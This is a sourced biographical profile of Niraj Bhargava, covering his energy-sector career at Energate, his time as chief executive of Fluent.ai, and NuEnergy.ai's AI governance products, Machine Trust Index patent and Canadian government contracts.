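# Niraj Bhargava: career and the founding of NuEnergy.ai

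## What did Niraj Bhargava do before he worked in AI?

Niraj Bhargava is a Canadian engineer and entrepreneur, and the co-founder and chief executive of NuEnergy.ai, an Ottawa company that works on AI governance. AI governance means the rules, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to decide how people may use AI and to verify that they comply. Before working in AI, he spent roughly 25 years in telephone equipment, thermostats, business education and electricity management. The best documented part of that time is his leadership of Energate, whose equipment helps utilities reduce the electricity their customers' air conditioners use on hot afternoons.

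Most public information about Bhargava's earlier years comes from short profiles that host institutions published, probably from text he or his employers supplied. Carleton University's *Niraj Bhargava*, for instance, is nearly identical to part of the notice that its business school, the Sprott School of Business (2014), published when it made him entrepreneur-in-residence. Agreement between two such profiles is weak evidence, since both may copy the same original.

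### Engineering, telecommunications and General Electric

Bhargava earned a Bachelor of Applied Science in systems design engineering, the study of how the parts of a complex technical system fit together, at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. He received his professional engineering licence in 1989, according to *Niraj Bhargava*, a biography held by the Ontario Energy Board, the province's energy regulator. He then earned an MBA from Ivey Business School and an international business certificate from the Stockholm School of Economics. The MBA is the best documented of these qualifications, because Ivey's own page, *Niraj Bhargava*, lists him in the class of 1991.

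Bhargava worked as an engineer at Bell-Northern Research, a telecommunications laboratory, and then in marketing and business development at the equipment maker Northern Telecom and at General Electric. He was also general manager of GE Energy Management. The profiles give no dates for these jobs, but all of them place the jobs before 1998.

Sources also differ on his role at GE Energy Management. The Ontario Energy Board and Sprott biographies describe him as its general manager. The Royal's *Niraj Bhargava*, a board member's profile from an Ottawa mental health hospital, calls him the "founding General Manager". Zonebourse's *Niraj Bhargava*, an entry in a French-language investors' database, lists him as a founder of GE Energy Management Services, which it dates to 1901. The database has presumably matched him to the wrong company or misread his title. Of these descriptions, "general manager"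 is the safest.

### Enerstat and the programmable thermostat

Bhargava next became president and chief executive of Enerstat Limited. The longer profiles all describe Enerstat as the first company to commercialise the electronic programmable thermostat. Until the mid-1970s, household thermostats used a strip of two metals that bent with the temperature and tipped a small bulb of mercury to switch on the furnace. The electronic version uses a microprocessor to follow a stored schedule of times and temperatures, so it can turn the heat down at night automatically.

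Some independent evidence on the claim to have been first points to work done before Bhargava. According to *Jerry Kathnelson*, an article on the popular history site Mysteries of Canada, Kathnelson, an engineer, devised the thermostat in the 1970s at the National Research Council, the federal laboratory in Ottawa, and first called it the "energy saving thermostat or Enerstat". Canada's national science museums hold a 1983 example with "enerstat" on its front. The museum record, Ingenium's *Thermostat*, lists the manufacturer as Valera Electronics, an Ottawa firm that developed the laboratory's design further and put it into production.

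So another company was producing a thermostat of that name six years before Bhargava had his engineering licence. Enerstat Limited may have succeeded Valera or bought the product from it, but the profiles don't mention the connection. The museum record is evidence that the thermostat was an early commercial product from Ottawa, but not that it was the first anywhere. The launch was almost certainly not Bhargava's work, and the wording of the profiles credits it to the company rather than to him.

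The Royal's profile credits Bhargava with leading Enerstat through "a turnaround and acquisition", but it doesn't give the buyer, price or year. The profile is the only source for this claim.

### Queen's University and Royal Roads

According to the Sprott account, Bhargava joined the business school at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, in 1998. He taught entrepreneurship, served as a director of the Executive MBA (a degree for working managers), and founded and ran the Queen's Centre for Enterprise Development. Expertise Finder's *Elspeth J. Murray, Queen's University*, a directory entry for another faculty member, independently confirms that the school's entrepreneurship centre used the initials QCED, but does not identify its founder. The Royal's profile calls it "QCED Inc.", which suggests that the centre was a separate company.

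He was dean of the business school at Royal Roads University in British Columbia from 2004 to 2006. These dates, which come from the text that Sprott and Carleton share, overlap with the start of Energate.

### When Bhargava ran Energate

The Government of Canada (2011) dates Energate's founding to 2004, the year the deanship began. Zonebourse lists four founders, Bhargava, Michael Delage, Jorge Deligiannis and Jerry Kathnelson, who had invented the Enerstat. It also lists Bhargava as chief executive from 1 January 2004. He is unlikely to have worked there full-time from that date, since he was about to spend two years running a business school on the other side of the country, and 1 January looks like a database default for entries that have only a year.

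Other people were there to do Energate's early work. Co-founder Michael Delage spent seven years building the company before he left for another in 2010, according to his American Security Project biography. According to The Royal's profile, Energate spent ten years "with Niraj as its leader". That roughly fits the period from 2004 to Bhargava's departure in October 2013, but only if it includes his years as dean.

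Bhargava probably co-founded Energate around the time he became dean and took over its daily management after he left Royal Roads in 2006, though the exact date is not established. He was certainly chief executive by June 2011, when a new vice-president reported to him, according to T&D World's *Louis Szablya Joins Energate as Vice President Marketing and Utility Solutions* (2011).

### How Energate's system lowered peak demand

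Energate's business was demand response, which means reducing or shifting customers' electricity use at peak times. On a hot weekday afternoon, most air conditioners in a city run at once. The utility must have enough generating capacity for those few hours, and power costs more to produce then. If it can reduce the peak, it can put off building a power plant.

Energate sold home equipment and utility software together as Consumer Connected Demand Response. The home equipment included a thermostat that could receive messages, wireless switches for heavy loads such as water heaters and pool pumps, and a display of energy use. The utility used the software to manage the load, and middleware connected it to the devices. Customers could change their own settings through a web portal.

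T&D World's *Demand Response Platform Approved and Deploying for Ontario Utilities* describes three ways a signal could reach the home. The oldest and simplest was a one-way pager network, but the utility could not use it to check whether a device had responded. The second was the network that carries smart meter readings. The third was the household's broadband connection, which was fast and two-way and let the utility verify the reduction in demand.

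A utility could then use the system for direct load control, in which it switches off or turns down the customer's equipment itself and pays a rebate. It could also use variable pricing, in which the utility sends only a price and the customer's thermostat responds to it.

Oklahoma Gas and Electric (OG&E) chose variable pricing, and its SmartHours programme became Energate's showcase. The summer peak ran from 2 p.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays, and the utility sent each household the peak price the day before. *Ontario*, a set of slides for a talk in Toronto (Bhargava, 2013), lists prices of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour off-peak and 11.3, 23 or 46 cents at peak, depending on the strain on the system. The meter sent the price to the thermostat by short-range radio. The thermostat then ran the air conditioner less when power was expensive, following the balance between comfort and cost that the customer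 had already chosen. Bhargava called this "Set and Forget".

Energate (2013) reported in June that homes with its thermostat had cut their peak use by an average of 2.02 kilowatts. In Greentech Media's *Oklahoma Gets Big Home Energy Savings Out of Smart Grid*, Bhargava said the partners had aimed for only 1 to 1.3 kilowatts. The article also reports about 40,000 enrolled households and a total reduction of 70 megawatts, which works out to 1.75 kilowatts per home, not 2. Bhargava's slides from three months later give "over 1.9". All three averages exceed the original target. They may differ because some enrolled homes lacked the thermostat, or because of rounding.

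It is less clear how much of this was due to Energate. Silver Spring Networks supplied the meter network, which a $130 million federal grant helped to fund, and an electricity price that could rise tenfold gave people a strong reason to cut back whichever thermostat they had. Energate's thermostat was also replaceable. ACHR News' *Carrier Partners With OG&E* records that the utility later arranged to take about 40,000 units from Carrier, a competitor. But automation does seem to have mattered, since few people would adjust a thermostat by hand every afternoon all summer.

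### Ontario

At home in Ontario, Energate began with direct control. Most of the province's smart meters lacked the radio that the Oklahoma system relied on, so the company used household broadband, with the city of Peterborough as its first client, according to Greentech Media's *Energate Launches Broadband Smart-Grid-to-Home Connection*. It kept a one-way radio option for homes without broadband. The rollout was part of a provincial programme called peaksaver PLUS, for which Energate had won approval after a competitive bid and a pilot in four areas in 2009 and 2010. T&D World put the pilot's best-case savings at "as much as 30 percent" of a household's electricity bill.

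In June 2012, Ontario's Smart Grid Fund awarded Energate C$2.9 million for a demonstration in up to 1,000 homes (Energate, 2012). When Energate signed the contract in November, the whole project had a budget of $7.8 million and an advisory board that included the heads of OG&E and Hydro Ottawa (Energate, 2012). The final number of homes was 733, according to the Government of Ontario's *Proactive consumers*, a page of results from the fund. Of the participants, 94% would recommend the system and 86% found it easy to use.

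In slides from September 2013, Bhargava criticized Ontario for installing more than 4.7 million smart meters while most homeowners saw only higher bills. The province's peak price was 12.4 cents, less than double the off-peak price of 6.7 cents, while Oklahoma's top price was ten times its lowest. He called for pricing that gave customers a choice and a reason to take part.

A later Ontario pilot gives his argument some support, although he had left Energate by then. In the summer of 2015, Energate and the utility PowerStream tried an optional tariff whose peak price varied with provincial demand. The average home cut its demand by 1.1 kilowatts, compared with 0.47 kilowatts under peaksaver PLUS, the direct control programme. Customers had volunteered for the new tariff, so part of the difference may come from who joined. They paid $74 less on average than they would have under ordinary time-of-use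 rates.

### Money, customers and patents

The Sprott notice credits Energate under Bhargava with raising over $15 million in capital and delivering over 40 utility projects. Outside sources support part of the $15 million figure. FinSMEs' *Energate Secures $7.2M in Series B Funding* (2010) reports that the investment fund Cycle Capital led the round and an Ontario government technology fund took part. The federal government reported $575,000 in research support from the National Research Council by October 2011. Together with the Smart Grid Fund money, these total about $10.7 million. The rest may be earlier investment, and it is uncertain whether the $15 million includes grants at all.

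The figure of 40 projects is the company's own count, but it is plausible. Energate claimed more than 20 utility customers in the United States in June 2012, and fifteen months later Bhargava cited "over 35 utilities" across North America in his slides. A utility can commission more than one project. The profiles also list three places on the Green 15, the accounting firm Deloitte's list of Canadian green technology companies. Evwind, a renewable energy news site, published a statement from a Deloitte executive about one of these awards.

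Patent Leaderboard's *Niraj Bhargava* lists two Energate patents, granted in 2013 and 2014, each titled "Thermostat unit" and shared with Jorge Deligiannis and Michael McGuire. Both are design patents, which in the United States protect how a product looks, not how it works. The company's technical patents include one on adaptive duty cycling, which limits a load by repeatedly switching it on and off. *Energate Inc*, a page in the patent database TREA, lists these technical patents under Deligiannis's name, and none of them is on Bhargava's list. Bhargava's third and last US patent, from 2023, is about measuring trust in AI, and Deligiannis is also a co-inventor.

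### Departure and sale

Bhargava was still chief executive of Energate when he gave his Toronto talk on 26 September 2013. On 25 October, Energate (2013) announced that he was leaving "to pursue other interests" and that Steve Dodds, its chief operating officer, was succeeding him. The company gave no further reason. Dodds had been in its management since 2007, and Tom Tamblyn now chaired the board.

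Energate stayed independent for nearly four more years. On 23 August 2017, Tantalus (2017), a supplier of smart grid technology to utilities, announced that it had bought the company. Energate then had 50 utilities and energy service providers as customers. Dodds was still chief executive and spoke for Energate in the announcement, so the sale took place under him, not Bhargava.

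## How did he move into AI and come to found NuEnergy.ai?

Bhargava's first job in AI was as chief executive of Fluent.ai, a Montreal speech recognition company that had hired him by spring 2017. He started NuEnergy.ai about a year after that. The New Energy Group, a consulting firm, came before both in his career, and its name seems to survive in NuEnergy.ai's legal name.

### The New Energy Group and Carleton

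By March 2014, five months after he left Energate, Bhargava was running The New Energy Group and advising several technology companies through it, according to the Sprott School of Business. The Royal's profile calls the firm "NewEnergy" and lists its fields as energy management, education and entrepreneurship, which closely match his career up to then. Neither source names a client or a colleague, so the firm may have been little more than his consulting practice.

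On 19 March 2014, Sprott made him its entrepreneur-in-residence, a post in which an experienced founder advises a school and its students. His two-year term started immediately. He already sat on the school's business advisory board. His job was to help improve the school's entrepreneurship programmes and to work with Carleton Entrepreneurs, the university's accelerator for new companies. In the announcement, he said he was passionate about "entrepreneurship, international development and sustainable energy" but did not mention AI.

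### Joining Fluent.ai

Fluent.ai started in 2015 at TandemLaunch, a Montreal incubator that helps turn research into companies. Vikrant Tomar was Fluent.ai's technical founder, and Bhargava was hired as chief executive. Some later profiles are unclear about this. For example, EP&T Magazine's *NuEnergy.ai leads on the Governance of AI*, a 2020 interview, calls him "CEO, founder and leader" of companies in energy and voice recognition, but he founded only the energy company.

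His starting date is uncertain. In an undated post on the data management site Dataversity, Angela Guess quoted a press release that called him the "new CEO" when Fluent.ai began selling its first software development kit, which lets other manufacturers build the technology into their products. By spring 2017 he was speaking for the company as chief executive, and it had only just begun to earn revenue, so the kit had probably not been on sale for long.

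### How Fluent.ai's software worked

Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa usually worked in two steps. One program transcribed the user's speech, and another interpreted the text. This took a lot of computing power, so the device normally sent the recording to a company's servers.

Fluent.ai's engineers trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to go directly from the sound of a command to the action the speaker wanted, without first converting the speech to text. The company later released a set of training recordings. According to *Speech Model Pre-training for End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (2019), each recording has three labels: an action, an object and a location. "Turn on the lights", "switch the lights on" and "lights on" all have the same labels: activate, lights, and no location. The set has 31 such combinations, and the network has to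 pick the right one for each recording.

*Fluent.ai efficient multilingual speech recognition and understanding on Arm Cortex MCUs* (Tomar, Myer and Joe, 2020) described how a later version ran on a small chip. One network continuously monitored audio for a wake phrase. When it detected the phrase, a second network processed the speech that followed and, if it recognised a valid command, sent the matching action to the device.

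The company said this design had three main advantages:

- **Accents:** A transcription program that mishears a word can mislead the program that interprets the text. A direct system only has to tell one command from another, and its developers can train it on the accents and languages its customers use.
- **Noise:** The same reasoning applies when background sound hides part of a sentence. Tomar and his co-authors also credited the training method, which optimises the whole system for the final action and not for an accurate transcript.
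- **Privacy:** The software was small enough to run on the device without an internet connection, so the recording did not have to leave the home. The engineers pointed to news reports that contract workers had listened to the recordings of people who used online assistants.

The software's main limitation was that it could handle only the kinds of command its developers had trained it on. In the press release, Bhargava acknowledged that converting speech to text might suit searches, but said it was inefficient when the user just wanted a device to do something.

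He was less careful about languages, telling the Ottawa Business Journal, "It doesn't matter what language you're speaking." The engineers made the weaker claim that the software could be trained to recognise any language, which requires someone to collect recordings first. Tomar and colleagues compared their software's memory use and processing load with those of a Google product, but gave no error rates for accented or noisy speech. The advantages are plausible, but these sources don't show how large they were.

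### The seed round and Bhargava's departure

Fluent.ai closed a seed round, an early investment in a new company, of C$1.8 million in April 2017. *Fluent.ai Raises CA$1.8 Million in Seed Financing* (2017), the announcement of 11 May, says the round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more than the company had set out to raise. The investors were:

- BDC Capital, the investment arm of Canada's state-owned business development bank
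- Danhua Capital, a Californian venture fund
- AI investors from the Creative Destruction Lab, a Toronto programme that connects start-ups with mentors and investors
- members of Maple Leaf Angels, a Toronto group of individual investors.

The company had five employees in Montreal and three part-time contractors in Ottawa, where Bhargava was its only full-time employee, according to Ottawa Business Journal's *Artificial intelligence startup Fluent.ai secures $1.8M in seed funding*. He planned to spend the seed funding on research and marketing. The first customers were outside North America, and he hoped to sell to makers of cars, electronics, medical equipment and telecoms products. The article's examples included a thermostat that obeyed spoken commands, so the new work had some connection to his old business.

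Bhargava expected to raise a larger round within 12 to 18 months, by about autumn 2018. He had probably started NuEnergy.ai by then. It is unclear when he left Fluent.ai, and he may have worked for both companies for a time. He was speaking as chief executive of NuEnergy.ai by 1 March 2019. That December, *Fluent.ai Announces New CEO and Board Member to Accelerate Company Growth* (2019) introduced Probal Lala, the chair of Maple Leaf Angels, as "permanent CEO". The word "permanent" suggests that someone had been filling the post temporarily. The announcement does not mention Bhargava.

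### When NuEnergy.ai began

NuEnergy.ai probably launched in early 2018. The earliest useful evidence is Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa developers espouse the responsibility and business case for ethical artificial intelligence*, which describes the firm as "roughly a year into business". The article opens by discussing an essay on facial recognition that the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini had published in Time magazine the month before. Time published the essay in February 2019, so the article dates from March 2019 and the firm's launch from around March 2018.

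Later accounts also point to 2018. In 2021 Communitech, a technology hub in Kitchener, Ontario, wrote that the firm had launched three years earlier, and its 2022 article, *Ottawa expands use of NuEnergy.ai trust platform*, says four years earlier. Both probably repeat the company's own description, so the second adds little support to the first. *NuEnergy.ai secures patent for its Machine Trust Index* (2023), a company press release, also traces the inventors' work to 2018. The index is the firm's method for scoring how trustworthy an AI system is.

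The patent's dates fit as well. *Methods and systems for the measurement of relative trustworthiness* (Bhargava, Speckeen and colleagues, 2023) lists an application date of 27 June 2019. But the company was already calling the method "patent-pending" on 1 March 2019, in *NuEnergy launches revolutionary methodology to build Trust across AI applications* (2019). The inventors had probably filed a provisional application, a preliminary US filing that gives them up to a year to submit the full one. If so, they filed it between late June 2018 and the end of February 2019, and must have worked out the basic idea by then.

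Invest Ottawa's job board, *Scaling Up*, gives a different founding year, 2015, which is before Bhargava is known to have worked in AI. The date may belong to an older company through which he later ran the AI business, and the firm's legal name gives some reason to think so.

### The legal name and the first research grant

Federal grant records list NuEnergy.ai's legal name as NewEnergy Community Inc., which closely resembles "NewEnergy", The Royal's short form for The New Energy Group. Bhargava may have turned his consulting company into an AI company or registered a new one under a familiar name. The resemblance suggests a connection, but neither the grant records nor the profiles state one.

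The name appears in the record of an early research grant, National Research Council Canada's *Developing the Machine Trust Index product*. The council, which had also supported Energate's research, agreed to contribute C$118,880 between 1 February 2019 and 31 January 2020. The money came from its Industrial Research Assistance Program, which helps Canadian firms develop new technology. The firm was to develop the data, methods and algorithms for answering questions about trust in an AI system, and build a database of the results to make later scores more accurate.

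The grant is good evidence of what the company was doing because the information comes from the funder, not from NuEnergy.ai's publicity. When the firm was about a year old, it was already developing a way to measure AI systems but was not yet selling a finished product. In March 2019 it said it would bring the measurement software to market that year.

The council also agreed to contribute C$275,250 in 2022 for *AI Governance Algorithms Development for Oversight* and C$75,000 in December 2024 for *Data Security and Generative AI Guardrails*. Both records give the same legal name and business number as the first, with NuEnergy.ai as the operating name.

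### The early team

Articles and press releases regularly call Bhargava a "co-founder" of NuEnergy.ai but do not identify any other founder. The patent is the best guide to who worked with him early on. It lists four co-inventors, but the company's 2023 announcement does not call any of them a co-founder.

Jorge Deligiannis co-founded Energate with Bhargava, so the two had known each other for years before they turned to AI.

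Evan Steeg brought a background in AI research. He completed his doctorate under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, according to the company's March 2019 press release, which calls Steeg a "NuEnergy.ai Associate". EP&T Magazine later described Bhargava as leading "a team of expert associates". The early company may therefore have relied more on outside specialists than on full-time staff.

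Gaston Gonnet is probably the computer scientist of that name who helped create Maple, a program for algebra and calculus, at the University of Waterloo. The announcement includes his title of doctor but no other information about him. Fred Speckeen is listed second on the patent, after Bhargava. Neither the patent record nor the announcement describes Speckeen's background or his role at the company.

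### Why he chose governance

Bhargava has explained why NuEnergy.ai works on governance, but not why he left Fluent.ai. In the 2020 interview, he said the company was qualified to develop algorithms but had "decided to focus our efforts on the governance of AI". In Communitech's *AI partnership prioritizes public trust*, published after the release of ChatGPT, he said the company had deliberately chosen this focus when it was formed.

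His comments from 2019 give two reasons. The first is that machine learning systems keep learning, so organisations "need to think differently about how we would manage it", as he told the Ottawa Business Journal. He often added that people cannot manage what they cannot measure. The second, from the March press release, is that organisations have many checks for deciding whether to trust a human employee, and he thought they now needed similar checks for machines.

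The second reason was commercial. He saw governments as a strong market because the public expects them to be highly trustworthy and their mistakes can have serious unintended consequences. The timing was also good, because the federal government was introducing its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire for rating the risk of automated decision systems, and NuEnergy.ai had already built it into its method. Assessing and monitoring trust was also a less crowded field for a small firm than building AI. When the company qualified for the government's list of approved AI suppliers in March 2019, it said it was the only supplier on the list that worked solely in that field.

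His earlier career may also have influenced the choice, though this is an inference from the order of his jobs. At Fluent.ai he had seen how a machine learning company builds and sells its products. He had also studied how boards oversee organisations. According to The Royal's profile, written while he was at Carleton, he had completed a company directors' course at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management and earned the ICD.D, a Canadian directors' qualification. In 2020 he was telling companies that their boards were accountable for AI just as they were for people.

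## What has NuEnergy.ai built and sold under his leadership?

NuEnergy.ai sells AI governance training, frameworks it writes with its clients, and the Machine Trust Platform, software for assessing and monitoring AI systems. Its main customer is the Canadian government, and its largest known contract is worth C$3.3 million. No one has published an evaluation of whether the platform makes AI systems safer or fairer.

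### Training, frameworks and software

The company usually starts with training. One of its first customers was the federal department Transport Canada, where it taught more than 50 senior leaders why AI needs governance and how to plan for it, according to EP&T Magazine. In October 2020, National Research Council Canada agreed to contribute C$38,324 towards a course for small and medium-sized firms, according to its *AI Governance Training for SME*.

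Next, the company and the client write a governance framework together. Bhargava said in an interview on the Ottawa Business Journal's *Techopia Live* that each framework reflects the client's values, its legal obligations and what its customers or stakeholders consider trustworthy. He explained in IT World Canada's *AI governance firm meets criteria to sell its services to the Government* that a bank would therefore need different questions and safeguards than a technology company would.

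The client then uses the Machine Trust Platform, which includes some tools from other suppliers, to answer questionnaires, run measurements and view the results. IT World Canada reported that 20 Canadian organisations were already using parts of the platform when the company launched the hosted version. Some tools still needed custom work to handle a particular client's data, so customers were buying consulting as well as software.

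### How an assessment works

Suppose an employer wants to check a program that ranks job applicants' résumés. According to IT World Canada, Bhargava has cited résumé screening as a use of AI that looks low-risk but can bias hiring. NuEnergy.ai's government clients have not released their assessments, so the steps below combine the company's descriptions with the method in Bhargava and his colleagues' patent.

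The employer first chooses its trust questions with NuEnergy.ai's help. It might ask whether the program treats men and women alike, whether applicants' data is secure, and whether anyone can explain a ranking. It also decides how much each question counts and which personal characteristics to treat as sensitive.

To test for bias, the software estimates how strongly a sensitive characteristic, such as gender, influences the rankings. It then shuffles the gender entries at random among the applicants, so they no longer carry any information, and measures the influence again. If the two results are about the same, gender made little difference. Repeating the shuffle shows how much of any gap could be due to chance. The test can miss indirect bias, because a program that never receives an applicant's gender may still pick it up from the name of a girls' school.

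Assessing privacy and transparency depends more on people's answers to questions such as who collected the training data, who has access to it, and how the developers built the model. Software can also check the data for gaps, contradictions and duplicates. The client decides whether a result is acceptable.

The employer also needs to repeat the assessment to watch for model drift, a shift in a system's behaviour or accuracy after deployment as data or conditions change. The patented system stores each score with its date, plots the scores over time and can alert users when one part of the score nears a "danger" range.

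The results then go to a dashboard for the board or senior managers, who can use it to compare the program with governance standards and find areas to improve.

### The Algorithmic Impact Assessment

One of the standards on the dashboard is the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a federal risk questionnaire with dozens of questions about possible harm, bias and transparency. Departments must complete it when they design a system and again before they deploy it, according to *Inside the black box reshaping Canada's benefits system*, an investigation by the Canadian news outlet Ricochet Media.

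A department can complete the AIA on NuEnergy.ai's platform alongside its own trust questions and see both sets of results together. This is convenient, but the department is still answering questions about its own system.

The Treasury Board, which oversees federal use of AI, told Ricochet Media that an AIA is required only for automated tools that directly affect people's rights, privileges or interests. A chatbot that helps staff look up benefit rules may not need one, even though a wrong answer could lead an employee to refuse a valid claim. For tools like that, a voluntary assessment on NuEnergy.ai's platform could be the main formal check.

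### How the Machine Trust Index works

The Machine Trust Index (MTI) turns the results of an assessment into one score from 0 to 100. Bhargava told VentureBeat that this makes the results easier for non-technical people to understand. The method is the subject of US patent 11,748,667, granted on 5 September 2023. The inventors had filed a provisional application on 27 June 2018.

Bhargava and colleagues list several kinds of input:

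- answers to trust questions, which can be yes or no, a choice from a list, or a number
- standard measures of performance, such as accuracy
- the results of the bias tests
- a rating of the training data
- the output of any programs written for that client.

The software lets the assessor measure the AI system's performance without relying on the developer's own figures. It can train the system on part of the data, test it on the rest, and repeat this with different splits.

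The patent describes two ways to combine the inputs. The first is principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the main patterns of variation in a set of measurements. The inventors use the term loosely, to cover any analysis with a similar aim. The second is a weighted sum:

Predicted trustworthiness of system i = F(Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the result on question j, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of that question for system i. The function F converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

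The software can then learn better weights. It compares each prediction with the system's "actual trustworthiness", a number based on user feedback and reported outcomes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the squared differences. The method's weakness is its reliance on feedback. An employer may be happy with a résumé program that unfairly rejects good applicants, and the rejected applicants may never know that a program ranked them.

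The software also identifies questions to drop. The inventors call a question useless if it always gets the same answer. Dropping such questions saves work, but a question that every system has passed so far may later reveal a rare and serious failure.

How much of this is in the product is unclear. The inventors describe the weighted sum as only one possible approach, and all the patent's main claims include automatic learning. Yet one government client did not complete an AIA for the platform because, according to Ricochet Media, it "doesn't technically use AI". Either the client did not count the learning as AI, or the version it bought works without it.

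The method treats an AI system as a "black box", meaning that the assessor examines its inputs and outputs, not its internal workings. But the method, as patented, relies on the assessor being able to obtain the training data and retrain the system. An organisation that rents a chatbot from a large AI company can usually do neither. In such cases, Bhargava told VentureBeat, "We essentially generate test data to get to the machine trust index."

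For the résumé program, this could mean writing pairs of résumés that are identical except for the applicant's name and checking whether the program ranks them differently. He did not describe the company's procedure in detail. How well any such test works depends on how closely the invented cases match real ones.

### Two objections to a single score

A hypothetical example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the résumé program gets these scores out of 100, and leave out the function F to keep the arithmetic simple:

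| Trust question | Score | Equal weights | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Privacy | 90 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Transparency | 90 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Absence of bias | 25 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| **Combined score** | | **75** | **85** |

The first objection is that one number can hide a serious failure. A board member who sees only a score of 75 might think the program is fairly good even if it does very badly on bias, which separate scores would make obvious. The dashboard probably gives some breakdown, since the platform measures privacy, bias and explainability separately and clients can use it to find weak areas. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether a board sees every score next to the total.

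A working group at IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, has defined a method that avoids this problem by giving an AI system seven separate trust scores, including ones for fairness and privacy. A client could also set a minimum score for each question, so that a 25 on bias fails the program regardless of its average. The patent's alerts for individual trust factors could serve a similar purpose.

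The other objection is that clients can choose their own standard. The employer raises the score from 75 to 85 by cutting the weight on bias from 0.25 to 0.1, without improving the program. If the employer dropped the bias question, the score would be about 92.

Bhargava replies that trust depends on the organisation and its stakeholders, so the index is "not one size fits all". This is reasonable up to a point, since a hospital should give more weight to data security than a business that holds no private data. The patent makes a similar comparison. But his reply does not justify changing the weights after seeing the results. Adapting the index to stakeholders also does not protect job applicants, who have the most to lose from a biased program, unless the employer consults them.

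The inventors say that scores are comparable only when the questions and weights are the same or similar, so one client's 85 is not necessarily better than another's 75. Clients could address much of this objection by fixing the weights before the assessment and publishing them with the score.

### Government pilots

NuEnergy.ai entered government mainly through Innovative Solutions Canada (ISC), a federal programme under which departments test and buy new Canadian products. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, was the first to test the platform, starting around the end of 2021. Communitech's *NuEnergy.ai pilots trust platform with RCMP* reported that the results could determine whether other departments would be allowed to try it.

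The next department to sign a contract was Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), on 4 February 2022. The contract was worth C$610,110 and ran until 30 November, according to ISED's *Contract Details*. *Data Centre Services*, the notice on the federal procurement site CanadaBuys, gives a slightly lower value of C$604,772. ISED awarded the contract without competition on the grounds that only one supplier could do the work.

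That August, Public Services and Procurement Canada, which buys goods and services for other departments, became the third federal client to test the platform, the company announced in *Government of Canada applies AI Governance to mitigate risks in Procurement* (2022). In December the RCMP extended its test for a second year to find out whether the platform could help police assess AI tools thoroughly and quickly, according to Communitech's *RCMP extends contract with NuEnergy.ai's Machine Trust Platform* (2022).

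Ricochet Media reports that the federal government spent a total of more than C$2.4 million on pilots from 2019 to 2022. NuEnergy.ai also received research support, separate from sales. Proposal Forge's *NewEnergy Community Inc*, a page that compiles federal grant data under the company's legal name, lists 12 contributions from the National Research Council totalling C$953,800.

In 2023 NuEnergy.ai completed the ISC tests and won approval for direct sales, which allowed any interested department to buy from it for three years but did not guarantee orders. In April 2023 Bhargava pitched a new contract to ISED but did not get it, according to emails that Ricochet Media obtained.

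### The benefits contract and later work

NuEnergy.ai made its largest known sale in 2024 to Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC), which was replacing the old computer systems behind Old Age Security, Employment Insurance and the Canada Pension Plan. ESDC hired the company to provide training, help write rules for AI, set up measurements and monitoring on the platform, and assess AI tools. The company announced the deal on 26 June in *NuEnergy contracts as the third-party assessor of AI within Canada's Benefits Delivery* (2024).

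The contract began on 8 April 2024 as a one-year agreement worth C$1.2 million, according to CanadaBuys' *NuEnergy.ai Machine Trust Platform*. One amendment added C$180,800 and two months, CanadaBuys records. CanadaBuys' *Amd 003 NuEnergy.AI's Machine Trust Platform* states that the next added C$1,618,725 and extended the work to 8 June 2026, bringing the total to C$3,319,375. These three amounts fall about C$320,000 short of that total, and the difference may be sales tax and an earlier amendment. The end date has passed, and there is no public sign of a renewal.

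NuEnergy.ai also sells to police forces. In December 2024 it announced a contract with York Regional Police, which serves an area north of Toronto. The work covered training, a review of the force's existing AI tools, and help with its AI policy, according to *NuEnergy.ai partners with York Regional Police on AI governance and education project* (2024). The announcement gives no price.

Bhargava spoke to the force's oversight board in November 2025, and his slides described the software as "Government of Canada approved". The description is fair in that the approval lets departments buy the software, but it could mislead a police board because the approval does not certify that the software's scores are accurate.

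### Is there evidence that the platform works?

These contracts show that departments wanted the product. Both the RCMP and ESDC extended their work with the company, which suggests they were somewhat satisfied but is weak evidence that the assessments were accurate or changed any decisions. An RCMP official said the force was pleased to continue and wanted to learn more about the platform's "potential", but did not report any results.

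ESDC has the best material for an evaluation but has kept nearly all of it secret. When Ricochet Media requested documents about the contract under Canada's access to information law, the department withheld 232 of 251 pages in full, mostly to protect NuEnergy.ai's commercial interests. These included almost all of the final report on the first year. The department also blacked out the details of five planned uses of the platform.

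A spokesperson said ESDC had used the software to assess chatbots that answer questions about benefit rules and procedures, but the department would not release those assessments. Bhargava and the company did not respond to the outlet's requests for comment.

Critics drew strong conclusions from this secrecy. Renée Sieber, who studies government use of AI at McGill University, suspected that the department had overpaid, since consultants often reuse existing frameworks. Ana Brandusescu, a doctoral researcher who works with Sieber, warned that "governance becomes a trade secret". Her warning is better supported, because the department did withhold the documents for commercial reasons. Sieber may be right about the price, but readers cannot judge what the department received without the missing pages.

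A useful evaluation could keep the company's software confidential. ESDC could say how many tools it assessed, how many it changed or rejected as a result, and whether the approved tools later caused problems. NuEnergy.ai could report how closely its scores matched later outcomes, a comparison it proposes in its own patent. It could also have two teams assess the same system separately and compare their scores.

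### Can NuEnergy.ai be an independent assessor?

NuEnergy.ai calls itself an independent third party, and Bhargava's main argument for this is that it chooses not to build AI algorithms. He told VentureBeat that many companies claim to understand responsible AI while "governing their own AI and marketing their own AI", which biases them.

This answers one concern well, because if NuEnergy.ai assesses a chatbot that ESDC buys from an outside supplier, it has no product of its own to protect. His claim needs a small qualification, since the National Research Council's 2022 grant was for developing algorithms that turn assessment results into recommendations for clients. Those are governance tools, though, not AI systems that the company would have to score. The patent goes further and describes software that helps developers build AI and suggests which algorithms to use. Selling that software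 would weaken Bhargava's argument, but the company does not appear to have done so.

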